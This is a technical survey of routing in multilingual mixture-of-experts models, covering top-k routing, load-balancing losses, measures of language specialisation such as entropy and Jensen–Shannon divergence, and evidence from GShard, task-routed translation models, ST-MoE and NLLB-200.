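# Language-specific and language-shared experts in multilingual mixture-of-experts models

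## How a router sends tokens to experts, and how routing by language is measured

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, selects only a few experts to process each piece of text. This lets engineers add parameters without adding much computation per word. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as the standard way to scale large language models.

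Many of these models handle dozens of languages. The router usually gets no label for a text's language, but during training it may learn to send Bengali to one group of experts and English to another. An expert is language-exclusive if one language dominates its use, and language-shared if several languages use it at similar rates. Where the two kinds occur in a model bears on the older question of whether a multilingual model turns its languages into a common internal form or keeps them apart. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that routers in open language models depend on language mostly in the early and late layers. The interpretation of that finding depends a good deal on how one measures routing.

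### What a transformer layer does with a token

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, self-attention first draws information from other tokens into each hidden state. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately by multiplying its hidden state by one matrix, applying a non-linear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. The layer adds what it has computed to the hidden state and passes the sum on. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network.

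A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with *E* feed-forward networks, called experts, which have the same shape but different weights. Attention is unchanged. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee et al., 2020) made this replacement in every other layer of a translation model with 600 billion parameters. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024) trained an open language model, mostly on English, with 64 experts per layer. Each token uses 8 of them, so only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters are active for each token. In each layer, the router can choose from about 4.4 billion combinations of 8 experts, which gives it many ways to treat tokens differently.

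### The router, step by step

The router is a single matrix $W$, one for each mixture-of-experts layer. It multiplies a token's hidden state $h$ and produces one score per expert:

$$s = W h$$

A softmax turns the scores into routing weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, a set $T$, and skips the rest. This is top-k routing. Each selected expert processes the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the routing weights:

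$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(h)$$

Suppose a token's weights over four experts are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and *k* is 2. Experts 1 and 2 run, and the layer returns 0.40 times the first output plus 0.30 times the second. OLMoE uses this version, as does *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), which simplifies it further by setting *k* to 1. In other descriptions, such as *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the router picks the top *k* first and applies the softmax only to those scores, which rescales 0.40 and 0.30 to about 0.57 and 0.43. The selected experts are the same either way, but the order matters for measurement because a softmax over all experts also assigns weight to experts that just missed selection and never ran.

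Some architectures add an always-on expert that processes every token. Because the router does not select this expert, its use does not indicate whether the other experts are language-shared.

Four open models appear repeatedly in the research on language. Bandarkar and colleagues list the models' dimensions, which differ enough to affect any comparison. The last column gives the share of tokens each expert would process if the router used all experts equally.

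| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts per token | Share under even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (Microsoft) | 32 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |

### Why training spreads tokens evenly

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Experts that receive tokens early in training improve, so the router sends them more, and the others learn little. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way and found that its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert came into use later, while the rest took up memory but processed almost no tokens.

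The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the ordinary prediction error. In the form that Fedus and colleagues use, it is

$$L = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert *i*, $P_i$ is the average routing weight of that expert over the batch, and α sets the strength, commonly 0.01. With one expert per token and perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals 1/*E* and the sum times *E* comes to 1. If all tokens go to one expert with full weight, it comes to *E*. The fractions $f_i$ are counts, and gradient descent cannot adjust a count directly, so the correction works through $P_i$: the more tokens an expert already receives, the harder training presses its routing weight down.

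The loss contains no term for language, but it affects how languages are divided among experts when the training data are lopsided. Suppose a model has four experts and a batch in which 90% of tokens are English, 5% French and 5% Bengali. If average weights match token shares, giving each language one expert and leaving the fourth idle yields a penalty of about 3.26 before multiplying by α. Spreading English over three experts and leaving the fourth to French and Bengali reduces it to 1.12. To reach 1, the fourth expert must also take English tokens, because each expert has to take 25% of the batch and French and Bengali together supply only 10%. An expert for Bengali alone would receive 5% of the batch, a fifth of an even share.

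The balancing penalty discourages giving a small language its own expert, but prediction error can outweigh this pressure, and having more experts relaxes it. With 64 experts, an even share is about 1.6% of tokens, so a language with 5% of the data could fill three experts, while one with 0.1% still could not fill one. Bandarkar and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why English tokens in the models they studied use a broad set of experts and other languages use a narrow one. They argue that training on English-heavy data with a balancing penalty produces many experts for English.

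The batch over which training computes the penalty also matters. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that common training software computes it separately on each small slice of a batch, often just a handful of text sequences. If a slice holds only computer code, the penalty still pushes the router to spread that code equally across all experts. When they computed the penalty over the whole batch instead, experts that clearly specialised in mathematics or code emerged. In a control run, small random samples drawn from the whole batch worked almost as well as the full batch, so the gain came almost entirely from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Their test concerned subject matter, but the arithmetic is the same for a slice that holds only Bengali. Two models with identical data and architecture could therefore differ in how far their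 experts specialise by language because of this setting, which few technical reports discuss.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a method that balances load without a penalty term and comes close to using experts evenly across the training data as a whole. Qiu and colleagues found that this method, too, gave better models when they balanced over the large batch.

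### The two extremes, and the need for parallel text

If a layer had a separate set of experts for each language, the experts selected for a token would be enough to identify its language. If every language used every expert at the same rate, the selection would carry no information about language. Real layers fall between these extremes, and the measures below show where.

Routers respond to subject matter as well as language, and the subjects of the available text differ by language. A study that compared routing on Bible verses in one language with routing on news in another would therefore give misleading results. For many low-resource languages, those with little text to train on, the available translated text is mainly the Christian Bible, according to *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024). The researchers found that language-identification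 software had the same problem of confusing differences of domain with differences of language.

Parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, removes most of it. The usual source is FLORES-200, which Meta built to test translation systems. According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), it contains 3,001 sentences, averaging about 21 words each, from 842 web articles. Translators worked from English originals taken from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's book sites, and a language was included only after human raters scored its translations at least 90 out of 100.

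That threshold does not guarantee quality. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a check by native speakers of the first 50 development sentences in four languages of FLORES+, the current version of the dataset. They accepted 34 sentences without correction in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. When a translation is that poor, unusual routing may reflect translation errors as much as the language itself.

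Parallel sentences also do not line up token by token, because the same sentence may take twice as many tokens in one language as in another, and word order may differ. Researchers therefore average routing over a sentence or a whole collection before comparing languages.

### Four measures

From here on, the example is a made-up layer that sends each token to one of four experts. The rows show the share of each language's tokens that goes to each expert.

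| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| French | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Bengali | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

**Activation frequency** is the share of a language's tokens for which a given expert is among the top *k*. For expert 4 it is 0.80 in Bengali and 0.10 in English. A language's frequencies across experts add up to *k*, so Chen and colleagues divide by *k* to get a distribution before computing entropy. Activation frequency counts only experts that ran. Bandarkar and colleagues prefer average routing weights for comparing whole layers, because counts gave sharper and noisier distributions, but they use counts to single out individual experts.

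**Entropy** expresses how widely a language spreads its tokens over the experts:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one expert receives all of a language's tokens and log *E* when all *E* experts receive equal shares. For four experts, the maximum is 1.39 in natural logarithms. English's entropy of 1.28 is equivalent to an even split over about 3.6 experts, and Bengali's 0.71 to an even split over about two.

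Studies apply this formula at different points, so their results are not interchangeable. Bandarkar and colleagues compute the entropy of each token's routing weights and then average the entropies. Khandelwal and colleagues first average the weights over a language, then compute the entropy. If half of a language's tokens go to expert 1 and half to expert 2, each with full weight, the first method gives an entropy of zero because each token uses only one expert. The second gives log 2, or about 0.69.

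**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares two distributions by way of their midpoint. If *p* and *q* are the rows for two languages and *m* is their average,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(p) + H(q)\bigr)$$

Mixing two identical rows changes nothing, so their divergence is zero. Mixing two rows that share no expert adds log 2 to their average entropy, so the maximum divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For English and Bengali, the midpoint is (0.225, 0.175, 0.15, 0.45), with an entropy of 1.285. The mean of the two languages' entropies is 0.994, so the divergence is 0.29. The divergence between English and French is 0.002. Chen and colleagues report one minus the divergence and call it routing similarity.

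Bandarkar and colleagues make full use of parallel text by comparing the routing of each sentence with that of its English translation, then averaging the divergences. Khandelwal and colleagues compute one routing distribution per language from 500 documents of web text, so differences in content may still affect their figures.

**Jaccard similarity** ignores the proportions and compares sets of experts. It is the number of experts two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. English and French both use experts 1 and 2 most, so their similarity is 1. Bengali uses experts 4 and 3 most, so its similarity to either language is 0. If we compare the top three experts instead, English and Bengali score 0.5, even though the routing hasn't changed. This is the lowest possible score, because any two sets of three drawn from four experts share at least two.

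A Jaccard similarity should therefore be compared with the value expected by chance. *RA-MoE* (2026) drew a million random pairs of sets of 8 experts out of 64 and got a mean similarity of 0.07, so a similarity of 0.4 between two languages in such a layer is far above chance. Studies also differ in which sets they compare. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' most used experts both layer by layer and over the whole model. Bandarkar and colleagues apply the same formula to pairs of tokens within a sentence to measure how consistently a language's tokens go to the same experts.

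### When falling entropy looks like growing separation

Comparing layers by Jensen–Shannon divergence can be misleading because the divergence rises when routing becomes more concentrated, even if each language's ranking of experts stays the same.

We can see this in the example by squaring every number in the English and Bengali rows and rescaling each row to sum to one. Doubling all the router's scores would change a single token's weights in the same way. English becomes roughly (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03) and Bengali (0.004, 0.004, 0.015, 0.977). The ranking of the experts within each language stays the same, but the entropy drops from 1.28 to 1.08 for English and from 0.71 to 0.13 for Bengali, and the divergence between them roughly doubles, from 0.29 to 0.57.

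In real models entropy does fall with depth, almost steadily, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that this trend swamped their plots of plain divergence. They divide it by the gap between the highest possible entropy and the mean entropy of the two distributions:

$$D(p,q) = \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)}{\log E - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(p)+H(q)\bigr)}$$

The denominator is an upper bound on the divergence, because the entropy of the midpoint cannot exceed log *E*. The result lies between 0 and 1.

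| Pair | Divergence | Entropy-normalised | Jaccard, top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| English–Bengali | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0 |
| French–Bengali | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0 |
| English–Bengali, sharpened | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0 |

The correction removes almost all of the effect of sharpening for English and Bengali. It works less well for similar languages. For English and French, the same squaring raises the normalised figure from 0.017 to 0.029, while the plain figure rises more than fourfold.

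Normalisation can also overcorrect. If two languages each use only one expert, and those experts differ, their routing is as separate as it can be, but their normalised divergence is log 2 divided by log *E*, which is 0.5 with four experts and only 0.14 with 128. The normalised figure therefore tends to understate how far apart languages are in layers where each relies on very few experts.

### Early and late layers in two kinds of model

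Research on routing by language began with translation models, most of which have two stacks of layers. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention step that draws on the encoder's output. Lepikhin and colleagues put experts in both stacks, as did Costa-jussà and colleagues. Routing by language means routing by the source language in the encoder and by the language of the translation in the decoder.

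Most current language models have only a decoder, a single stack that processes the text so far and predicts the next token without cross-attention. Its early layers are close to the input, like an encoder's first layers, and its late layers are close to the output, like a decoder's last layers. The middle of the stack corresponds roughly to the end of an encoder and the start of a decoder, so "late encoder layers" in a translation study are closer to the middle of a language model than to its end. The match is loose for the decoder's first layers because they are also close to an input, the target-language words already written.

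Researchers also choose where to divide a single model's layers into groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, Bandarkar and colleagues treat layers 8 to 35 as the middle when they intervene in the routing. Chen and colleagues divide the same model in two ways. When they switch off language-exclusive experts to test the effect, they use the first five layers, the central five and the last five, which leaves more than two thirds of the layers in no group. When they steer the router to improve performance, they treat layers 10 to 39, counting from zero, as the middle.

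## Routing by token and routing by task in Google's translation models

By 2020, Google's translation researchers wanted a single model for about a hundred languages. Languages with little training text benefit from sharing parameters with other languages, an effect called positive transfer, but languages with plenty of text tend to do worse because a hundred others compete for the same parameters. Lepikhin and colleagues considered a model in which all languages share some sub-networks and each language has others to itself. However, the number of possible divisions grows too fast with the number of languages for anyone to search through them by hand. They hoped a router would learn a good division from the data.

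The router in GShard received no language labels or information about which languages are related. Training used about 13 billion sentence pairs collected from the web, all translations from 100 languages into English. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The largest version of GShard, with 2,048 experts per layer, averaged 44.3 BLEU, compared with 36.9 for a single dense model with 2.3 billion parameters and 30.8 for a hundred separate models, one per language.

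These scores give some indirect evidence about sharing. In 12-layer models, increasing the number of experts per layer from 128 to 512 added 3.3 points, and increasing it to 2,048 added only another 1.3. High-resource languages gained the most. The dense model, in which languages share every parameter, outperformed the smallest mixture-of-experts model most clearly on low-resource languages. Lepikhin and colleagues concluded that extra experts reduce sharing, so low-resource languages lose some transfer. That is plausible, but they inferred it from translation quality and did not report which languages used which experts. Since the model translated only into English, its decoder also had no output languages to separate.

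### Choosing experts for a whole sentence or task

A model like this is expensive to run. Each token of a sentence can go to different experts, so a server has to keep all of them in memory, usually across many chips, and send tokens back and forth for every word it writes. Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Distillation*, tested whether the router could make one choice for a whole sentence or a whole task instead. The three options are:

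$$\text{token:}\quad g_s = \mathrm{GATE}(x_s)$$

$$\text{sentence:}\quad g_s = \mathrm{GATE}\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} x_t\Bigr)$$

$$\text{task:}\quad g_s = \mathrm{GATE}(\text{task}_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the hidden state of token *s*, *S* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and GATE is the router, which picks two experts. With task routing, the text does not affect the choice. A task can be a target language, in which case French to English and German to English are the same task, or a language pair, in which case they are different tasks.

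The first experiment covered 30 directions, 15 languages to and from English, with training data ranging from 64 million sentence pairs for Czech to about 156,000 for Gujarati. The dense baseline had 142 million parameters. Putting 32 experts in every other layer raised this to 533 million. Kudugunta and colleagues report these average BLEU scores:

| Encoder routing | Decoder routing | All directions | Into English | From English |
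|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | None | 20.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| Token | Token | 22.6 | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 19.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| Language pair | Language pair | 21.4 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| Target language | Target language | 22.9 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Language pair | Token | 22.4 | 25.6 | 20.3 |
| Target language | Token | 22.3 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| Token | Language pair | 23.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
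| Token | Target language | 23.6 | 26.0 | 21.1 |

The researchers write that every kind of task routing beat token routing, but three of the six combinations in the table scored below 22.6. The best result came from routing by token in the encoder and by target language in the decoder. Routing by target language in the encoder as well lowered the score by 0.7 points. So the decoder did well with a fixed set of experts for each output language, while the encoder did better with experts chosen for each token. The model also seems to need to learn which experts to use for each task. When the researchers assigned them in advance, it scored 25.0 translating into English but only 10.2 translating from English.

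Task routing in the decoder raised the peak translation speed by a factor of 1.87. Communication between chips took 26.9% of each step with token routing and almost none with task routing. Keeping token routing in the encoder has little effect on speed, because the decoder takes about 200 times as long per step. The usual alternative is distillation, which trains a small dense model to imitate the large one. On eight translation directions, a distilled model averaged 26.9 BLEU, compared with 29.0 for a task-routed model that runs at the same speed.

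Kudugunta and colleagues then trained models with 128 experts per layer and 13 billion parameters to translate 102 languages to and from English (204 directions). All the mixture-of-experts versions routed by token in the encoder.

| Decoder routing | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 18.6 | 30.4 |
| Token | 20.5 | 36.3 |
| Language pair | 20.7 | 35.5 |
| Target language | 20.8 | 34.9 |

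Task routing now made translation up to 2.6 times as fast, and the decoder needed only 201 million parameters at a time instead of 6.5 billion. Quality from English was about the same for all three kinds of routing, but routing by target language lowered the score into English by 1.4 points. The researchers suspect that dividing experts by task limits transfer between languages, but for most languages a shortage of parameters for writing English seems a better explanation. Under target-language routing, all the directions into English count as one task and share the same two experts in each decoder layer. Routing by language pair can give them different experts, and it scored higher. The 25 languages with the least data fit the transfer explanation better, since they scored 29.9 with target-language routing and 29.2 with language-pair routing.

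### Whether languages separate when the router is free

To see what a router does without such constraints, Kudugunta and colleagues ran their large token-routed model on nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language. They plotted how often each translation direction used each expert in the first and last layers of the encoder and decoder.

| Layer | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
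| First encoder layer | No clear pattern | Slight preferences that vary with the target language |
| Last encoder layer | All languages slightly prefer the same few experts | Slight preferences that vary with the target language |
| First and last decoder layers | All languages slightly prefer the same few experts | Slight preferences that vary with the target language, similar for related languages |

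Routing separated the languages only when the target language varied, and then only slightly. The source language had little visible effect, even in the first encoder layer. The encoder results for translation from English are more surprising, because the input is the same English sentence except for a marker at the start that specifies the target language. Attention can carry that information to the other tokens, so an encoder's router may respond to the target language as well as the source.

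In the decoder, Spanish and Catalan had similar patterns of expert use, as did Russian and Ukrainian. Kudugunta and colleagues conclude that "task-level decisions emerge naturally in the decoder", which is a strong claim given that they call the preferences slight. They gave no divergence or entropy figures, so it is hard to tell how far the patterns differ, and they did not plot the middle layers of the encoder or decoder. The similarities between related languages also did not carry over to the model that routes by target language, where Urdu, Telugu and Tamil shared an expert, and so did Turkish, Uzbek and Ukrainian, but Spanish and Catalan used different ones.

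Tourni and Naskar (2023), in *Direct Neural Machine Translation with Task-level Mixture of Experts models*, applied task routing to direct translation between languages other than English. Their models covered 108 languages and had 16 or 64 experts. With 16 experts, the best versions beat both bilingual models and translation through English for seven language pairs, but translation through English remained better in nine cases.

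One of their tests shows how much the choice of experts can matter. For Korean to Japanese, a 16-expert model scored 42.6 BLEU when they gave the router the label for English to Japanese, but only 2.7 with the label for Korean to English. The experts for writing English were apparently useless for writing Japanese. In the 64-expert model, however, both labels gave scores below 1, and only the correct label, Korean to Japanese, worked, giving 25.3. These results are too erratic to support a general rule about what the experts had learned.

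Tourni and Naskar also plotted routing in the last encoder and decoder layers of a 16-expert model that routes by target language, after one million and two million training steps. In the decoder, language pairs with the same target language at first shared experts, while pairs with different targets used different ones. By the end of training, the experts used by pairs with different targets overlapped considerably. Routing in the encoder changed little, and most pairs mainly used the same few experts throughout.

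Language pairs with the same target share experts by design, because the router's only input is the target language. The real finding is the later overlap between different target languages. Some overlap is unavoidable, since if each of 108 target languages uses two of 16 experts, an expert serves 13 or 14 languages on average. But the router still determines which languages share experts, and for the pairs in the plots, sharing increased with further training. These results come from one model at two points in training, so the trend may not be general.

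### A multilingual model without language experts

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found no specialisation by language. Their model also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learned to fill in blanks in text rather than to translate. The encoder and decoder each have six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts per layer. They trained one version on English and another on web text in over 100 languages, then passed a batch of text through each version and read the tokens that individual experts received.

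In the English version, some encoder experts mainly handled punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. The multilingual version had similar experts, which received English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens without separating them by language. One expert received English "for", French "pour" and Chinese and Japanese words for "and".

This conflicts less with the translation results than it seems to. Zoph and colleagues inspected only the encoder of the multilingual version, and Kudugunta and colleagues also saw little effect of the source language in the encoder. The translation model separated languages most clearly in the decoder. The only result for ST-MoE's decoder is a general one, that its experts hardly specialised in anything. The markers that stand for blanks had a routing entropy of 3.4 in every decoder layer, close to the maximum of 3.5, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder.

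Reading lists of tokens is also a weak test of language specialization. If an expert handled 10% of French tokens and 5% of Japanese ones, its list would still look mixed, even though it received French tokens at twice the rate. Detecting this difference would require activation frequencies for each language, preferably measured on parallel text. Zoph and colleagues did not report these frequencies.

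### Could load balancing explain the result?

Zoph and colleagues attribute the lack of language experts to balancing load over small slices of a batch, which they call groups. Qiu and colleagues later tested this practice with mathematics and code. In the encoder, a group has 2,048 tokens, usually from two to four sequences of text, each in a single language.

Suppose French has eight of the 32 experts to itself. In a group of four 512-token sequences, one of them French, those eight experts receive 64 tokens each, which is an even share. The group can be perfectly balanced if the other three languages divide up the remaining experts. But in a group of four French sequences, the same eight experts would receive 256 tokens each, and the balancing penalty would be four times its minimum.

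Each expert can also process only a fixed maximum number of tokens from a group, and any excess tokens skip the layer's experts. With the setting Zoph and colleagues used for their largest model, the limit is 1.25 times an even share, or 80 tokens. The eight French experts could then process at most 640 tokens of the all-French group, and at least 1,408 would skip the experts.

With over 100 languages and 32 experts, no fixed assignment of experts to languages can suit every mixture of two to four languages. It is safer for the router to spread each language over all the experts and have them specialize in things that nearly every text contains, such as numbers, names and function words. Zoph and colleagues found experts of this kind. They also suspect that small groups made multilingual training less stable, because the few languages to be balanced change from group to group.

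The translation models also balanced load within groups, so the explanation has to account for them. Lepikhin and colleagues set the penalty and the token limit separately for each group. But a translation example is usually a single sentence. At 30 tokens per sentence, a group of 2,048 tokens would contain nearly 70 sentences, probably in dozens of languages. An expert that favours one language could then fill the rest of its share with tokens from others, so a mild preference would do little to unbalance the load. The models also differ in other ways, including their training task and number of experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

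A more direct test is to balance over the whole batch and see whether language experts appear. Zoph and colleagues found that a global balancing loss usually gave worse balance and a worse model, but they did not report how it affected routing by language. Qiu and colleagues, however, found that global balancing improved models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. The token limit may be one reason the results differ. If training balances over the whole batch but still limits how many tokens each expert can take from a group, an all-French group can overload the French experts and lose many of its tokens. Small groups are a likely cause of the ST-MoE result, but none of these teams changed only the groups and measured routing by language.

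## NLLB-200, a translation model for 202 languages

Kudugunta and colleagues called the language preferences in Google's routers slight and published no figures for them. Clearer evidence came from NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 to translate between any two of 202 languages. Meta plotted how similarly the languages use the model's experts. It also published the model's weights, so researchers at Naver Labs Europe could remove most of the experts and measure the effect on translation.

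The model described in *No Language Left Behind* has 54.5 billion parameters, with 24 layers in the encoder and 24 in the decoder. Every fourth layer has 128 experts, so the encoder and decoder each have six expert layers, and the model has 1,536 experts in total. The experts hold about 95% of the parameters, but each token goes to only two experts per expert layer, so translation takes about as much computation as in a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters.

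Meta's researchers chose this layout by testing alternatives. They measured quality with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a human translation. Models with experts in every fourth layer averaged 47.7, compared with 47.3 for every second layer and 47.5 for every sixth. In an earlier test on 53 languages, 32 experts per layer worked as well as 64, so good translation doesn't seem to require as many experts as languages.

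### Keeping the target language out of the encoder

A translation model needs a signal for which language to write. In Google's model, a marker at the start of the source sentence gave the target language, and routing in the encoder varied slightly with it. NLLB-200 has two markers. One gives the source language at the start of the source sentence, and the other gives the target language at the start of the decoder's input. For a source sentence *W*, a source language $\ell_s$ and a target language $\ell_t$, the model computes

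$$H = \mathrm{encoder}(W, \ell_s)$$

$$v_{i+1} = \mathrm{decoder}(H, \ell_t, v_1, \dots, v_i)$$

where *H* is the encoder's output and $v_1$ to $v_i$ are the tokens of the translation so far. The target language does not appear in the first equation. The encoder therefore computes the same hidden states for an English sentence whether the translation will be in French or Yoruba, and its routers cannot respond to the difference.

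Meta's researchers chose this design to help the model translate between languages it had not seen paired in training. The 202 languages form 40,602 translation directions, and the training data covered only 2,440 of them, or 6%. The researchers found that giving the encoder the target language made translation worse in the untrained directions. They accepted slightly lower quality in the trained directions to avoid this.

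The design makes the encoder's routing easier to interpret, because any difference between languages there must come from the source. It may also make the late encoder layers more alike across languages, because a common format suits a decoder that may have to translate their output into any of the other 201 languages. Meta's researchers did not report how routing changes when the encoder receives the target language, so the size of this effect is unknown.

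### Comparing the routing of 53 languages

To compare languages, Meta's researchers ran sentences from FLORES-200 through a model and recorded each token's routing weights over all the experts, before the selection of the top two. They then averaged the weights over all of a language's tokens:

$$G_{\text{lang}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{lang}}|} \sum_{x_t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{lang}}} G_t$$

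$G_t$ is the vector of routing weights for token $x_t$, and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{lang}}$ is the set of tokens in the language. These tokens come from source sentences in the encoder and from translations in the decoder. The decoder received the human translation as its preceding text instead of its own output. This kept the content parallel in both stacks and prevented translation errors from affecting the routing.

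The researchers compared each pair of languages by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 for two languages with identical routing and 0 for two that share no experts. In the made-up layer with four experts, it is 0.99 for English and French and 0.30 for English and Bengali. The researchers drew heatmaps of the similarities for the first and last expert layers of each stack.

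| Expert layer | Routing across languages |
|---|---|
| First in the encoder | Some separation |
| Last in the encoder | Similar for all languages |
| First in the decoder | Similar for all languages |
| Last in the decoder | Clear separation, with related languages close together |

In the last decoder layer, languages of the Atlantic-Congo family, such as Yoruba and Chokwe, used similar experts. Sindhi and Urdu also used experts similar to each other's, as did Cantonese and Mandarin. From the source sentence to the translation, the layers go from partly language-specific to shared and back to language-specific. Bandarkar and colleagues later found the same order in open language models, which have a single stack of layers.

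Some of the grouping by family may be due to shared script. Sindhi and Urdu are related, but they also both use the Arabic script, so they share many tokens. The last decoder layer comes just before the next token is predicted, so shared tokens could bring languages together there even if they had little else in common. But script alone cannot explain the Atlantic-Congo group, since French, Finnish and Vietnamese also use the Latin alphabet.

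The result for the first decoder layer is harder to explain. This layer is as close to the words of the translation as the first encoder layer is to the words of the source, yet only the encoder layer separated languages, so being close to the input isn't enough to make routing language-specific. By the time the decoder layer routes a token, cross-attention has already added information from the encoder to the token's hidden state. This may make hidden states more alike across languages, but the researchers did not test it.

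### The heatmaps come from a smaller model

These heatmaps do not show the released NLLB-200. Meta's researchers made them with a smaller model, which they had trained to compare design choices.

| | Model in the heatmaps | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 53 | 202 |
| Translation directions in training | 110 | 2,440 |
| Layers per stack | 24 | 24 |
| Expert layers per stack | 12 | 6 |
| First expert layer | 2nd | 4th |
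| Experts per expert layer | 64 | 128 |
| Length of the hidden state | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The two models' experts start at different layers, which matters most for the early encoder. In the smaller model, the separation between languages appears in the second encoder layer, but NLLB-200 has no router until the fourth, by which point some of that separation may have gone. The heatmaps also cover only four of the smaller model's 24 expert layers, so they do not show where routing changes from language-specific to shared, or how abruptly.

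Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale, who also worked on NLLB-200, report the same analysis in nearly the same words in *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022). They describe counting each token's first-choice expert rather than averaging routing weights, but the 53 languages and the conclusions are the same. The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence.

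In the *Nature* version of the NLLB work, Costa-jussà and colleagues show heatmaps for a different set of languages, including six Arabic dialects. The late decoder again separates languages, with distinct groups for the Arabic dialects, the Benue-Congo languages and those in the Devanagari script, and the late encoder again looks uniform. They describe the early decoder more cautiously, as less language-specific than the late decoder, and do not discuss the early encoder. They do not specify in the main text which model they used.

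Like plain Jensen–Shannon divergence, cosine similarity depends on how concentrated the routing is. Suppose the router in the made-up layer spread half of every language's weight evenly over the four experts and left the other half as it was. The similarity between English and Bengali would rise from 0.30 to 0.73, although the order of the experts by weight would stay the same for each language. A uniform heatmap may therefore hide differences in which experts get the most weight for each language.

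### Random experts, and why English uses so many

Elbayad and colleagues also counted how many experts it takes to cover half of the tokens in each translation direction. In the decoder, this number was highest when the target language was English and lowest when it was a low-resource language. Load balancing would favour this pattern, as it does in language models trained mostly on English. More than 99% of the training sentence pairs include English, and the model learned to translate each pair both ways, so about half of all target sentences were English, enough to fill about 32 of the 64 experts in a decoder layer.

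To test how much the choice of experts matters, Elbayad and colleagues replaced the router's two choices with two random experts and measured how far chrF++ fell. Scores fell the most, proportionally, for translation between two languages other than English, less for translation from English, and least for translation into English. Within each group, low-resource directions generally lost more than high-resource ones. They concluded that many decoder experts are dedicated to writing English. If so, a random choice is much more likely to include an expert that can handle English than one that can handle Kikuyu.

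The loss was smaller in models trained with stronger regularisation, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting. The amount of specialisation therefore depends on training settings as well as on the languages.

They also checked whether a token's expert in one layer predicts its expert in the next. They found almost no link in the encoder, but they did find one in the decoder. This is weak evidence for routing by language. The target language stays the same from layer to layer, so routing by it would produce such a link, but so would routing by a token's part of speech, which also stays the same. The measure also records only the strongest link between any two experts.

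### Finding the experts a language uses most

The released model takes up about 100 gigabytes and needs at least four graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who only wants to translate Korean into French may not need most of it. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) tried removing the experts that a given translation direction uses least, without any further training. Meta's researchers had already used their heatmaps to study whether language-specific experts emerge in such a model, although Koishekenov and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had. The pruning study was new in testing the released model and in measuring how much removing experts harms translation.

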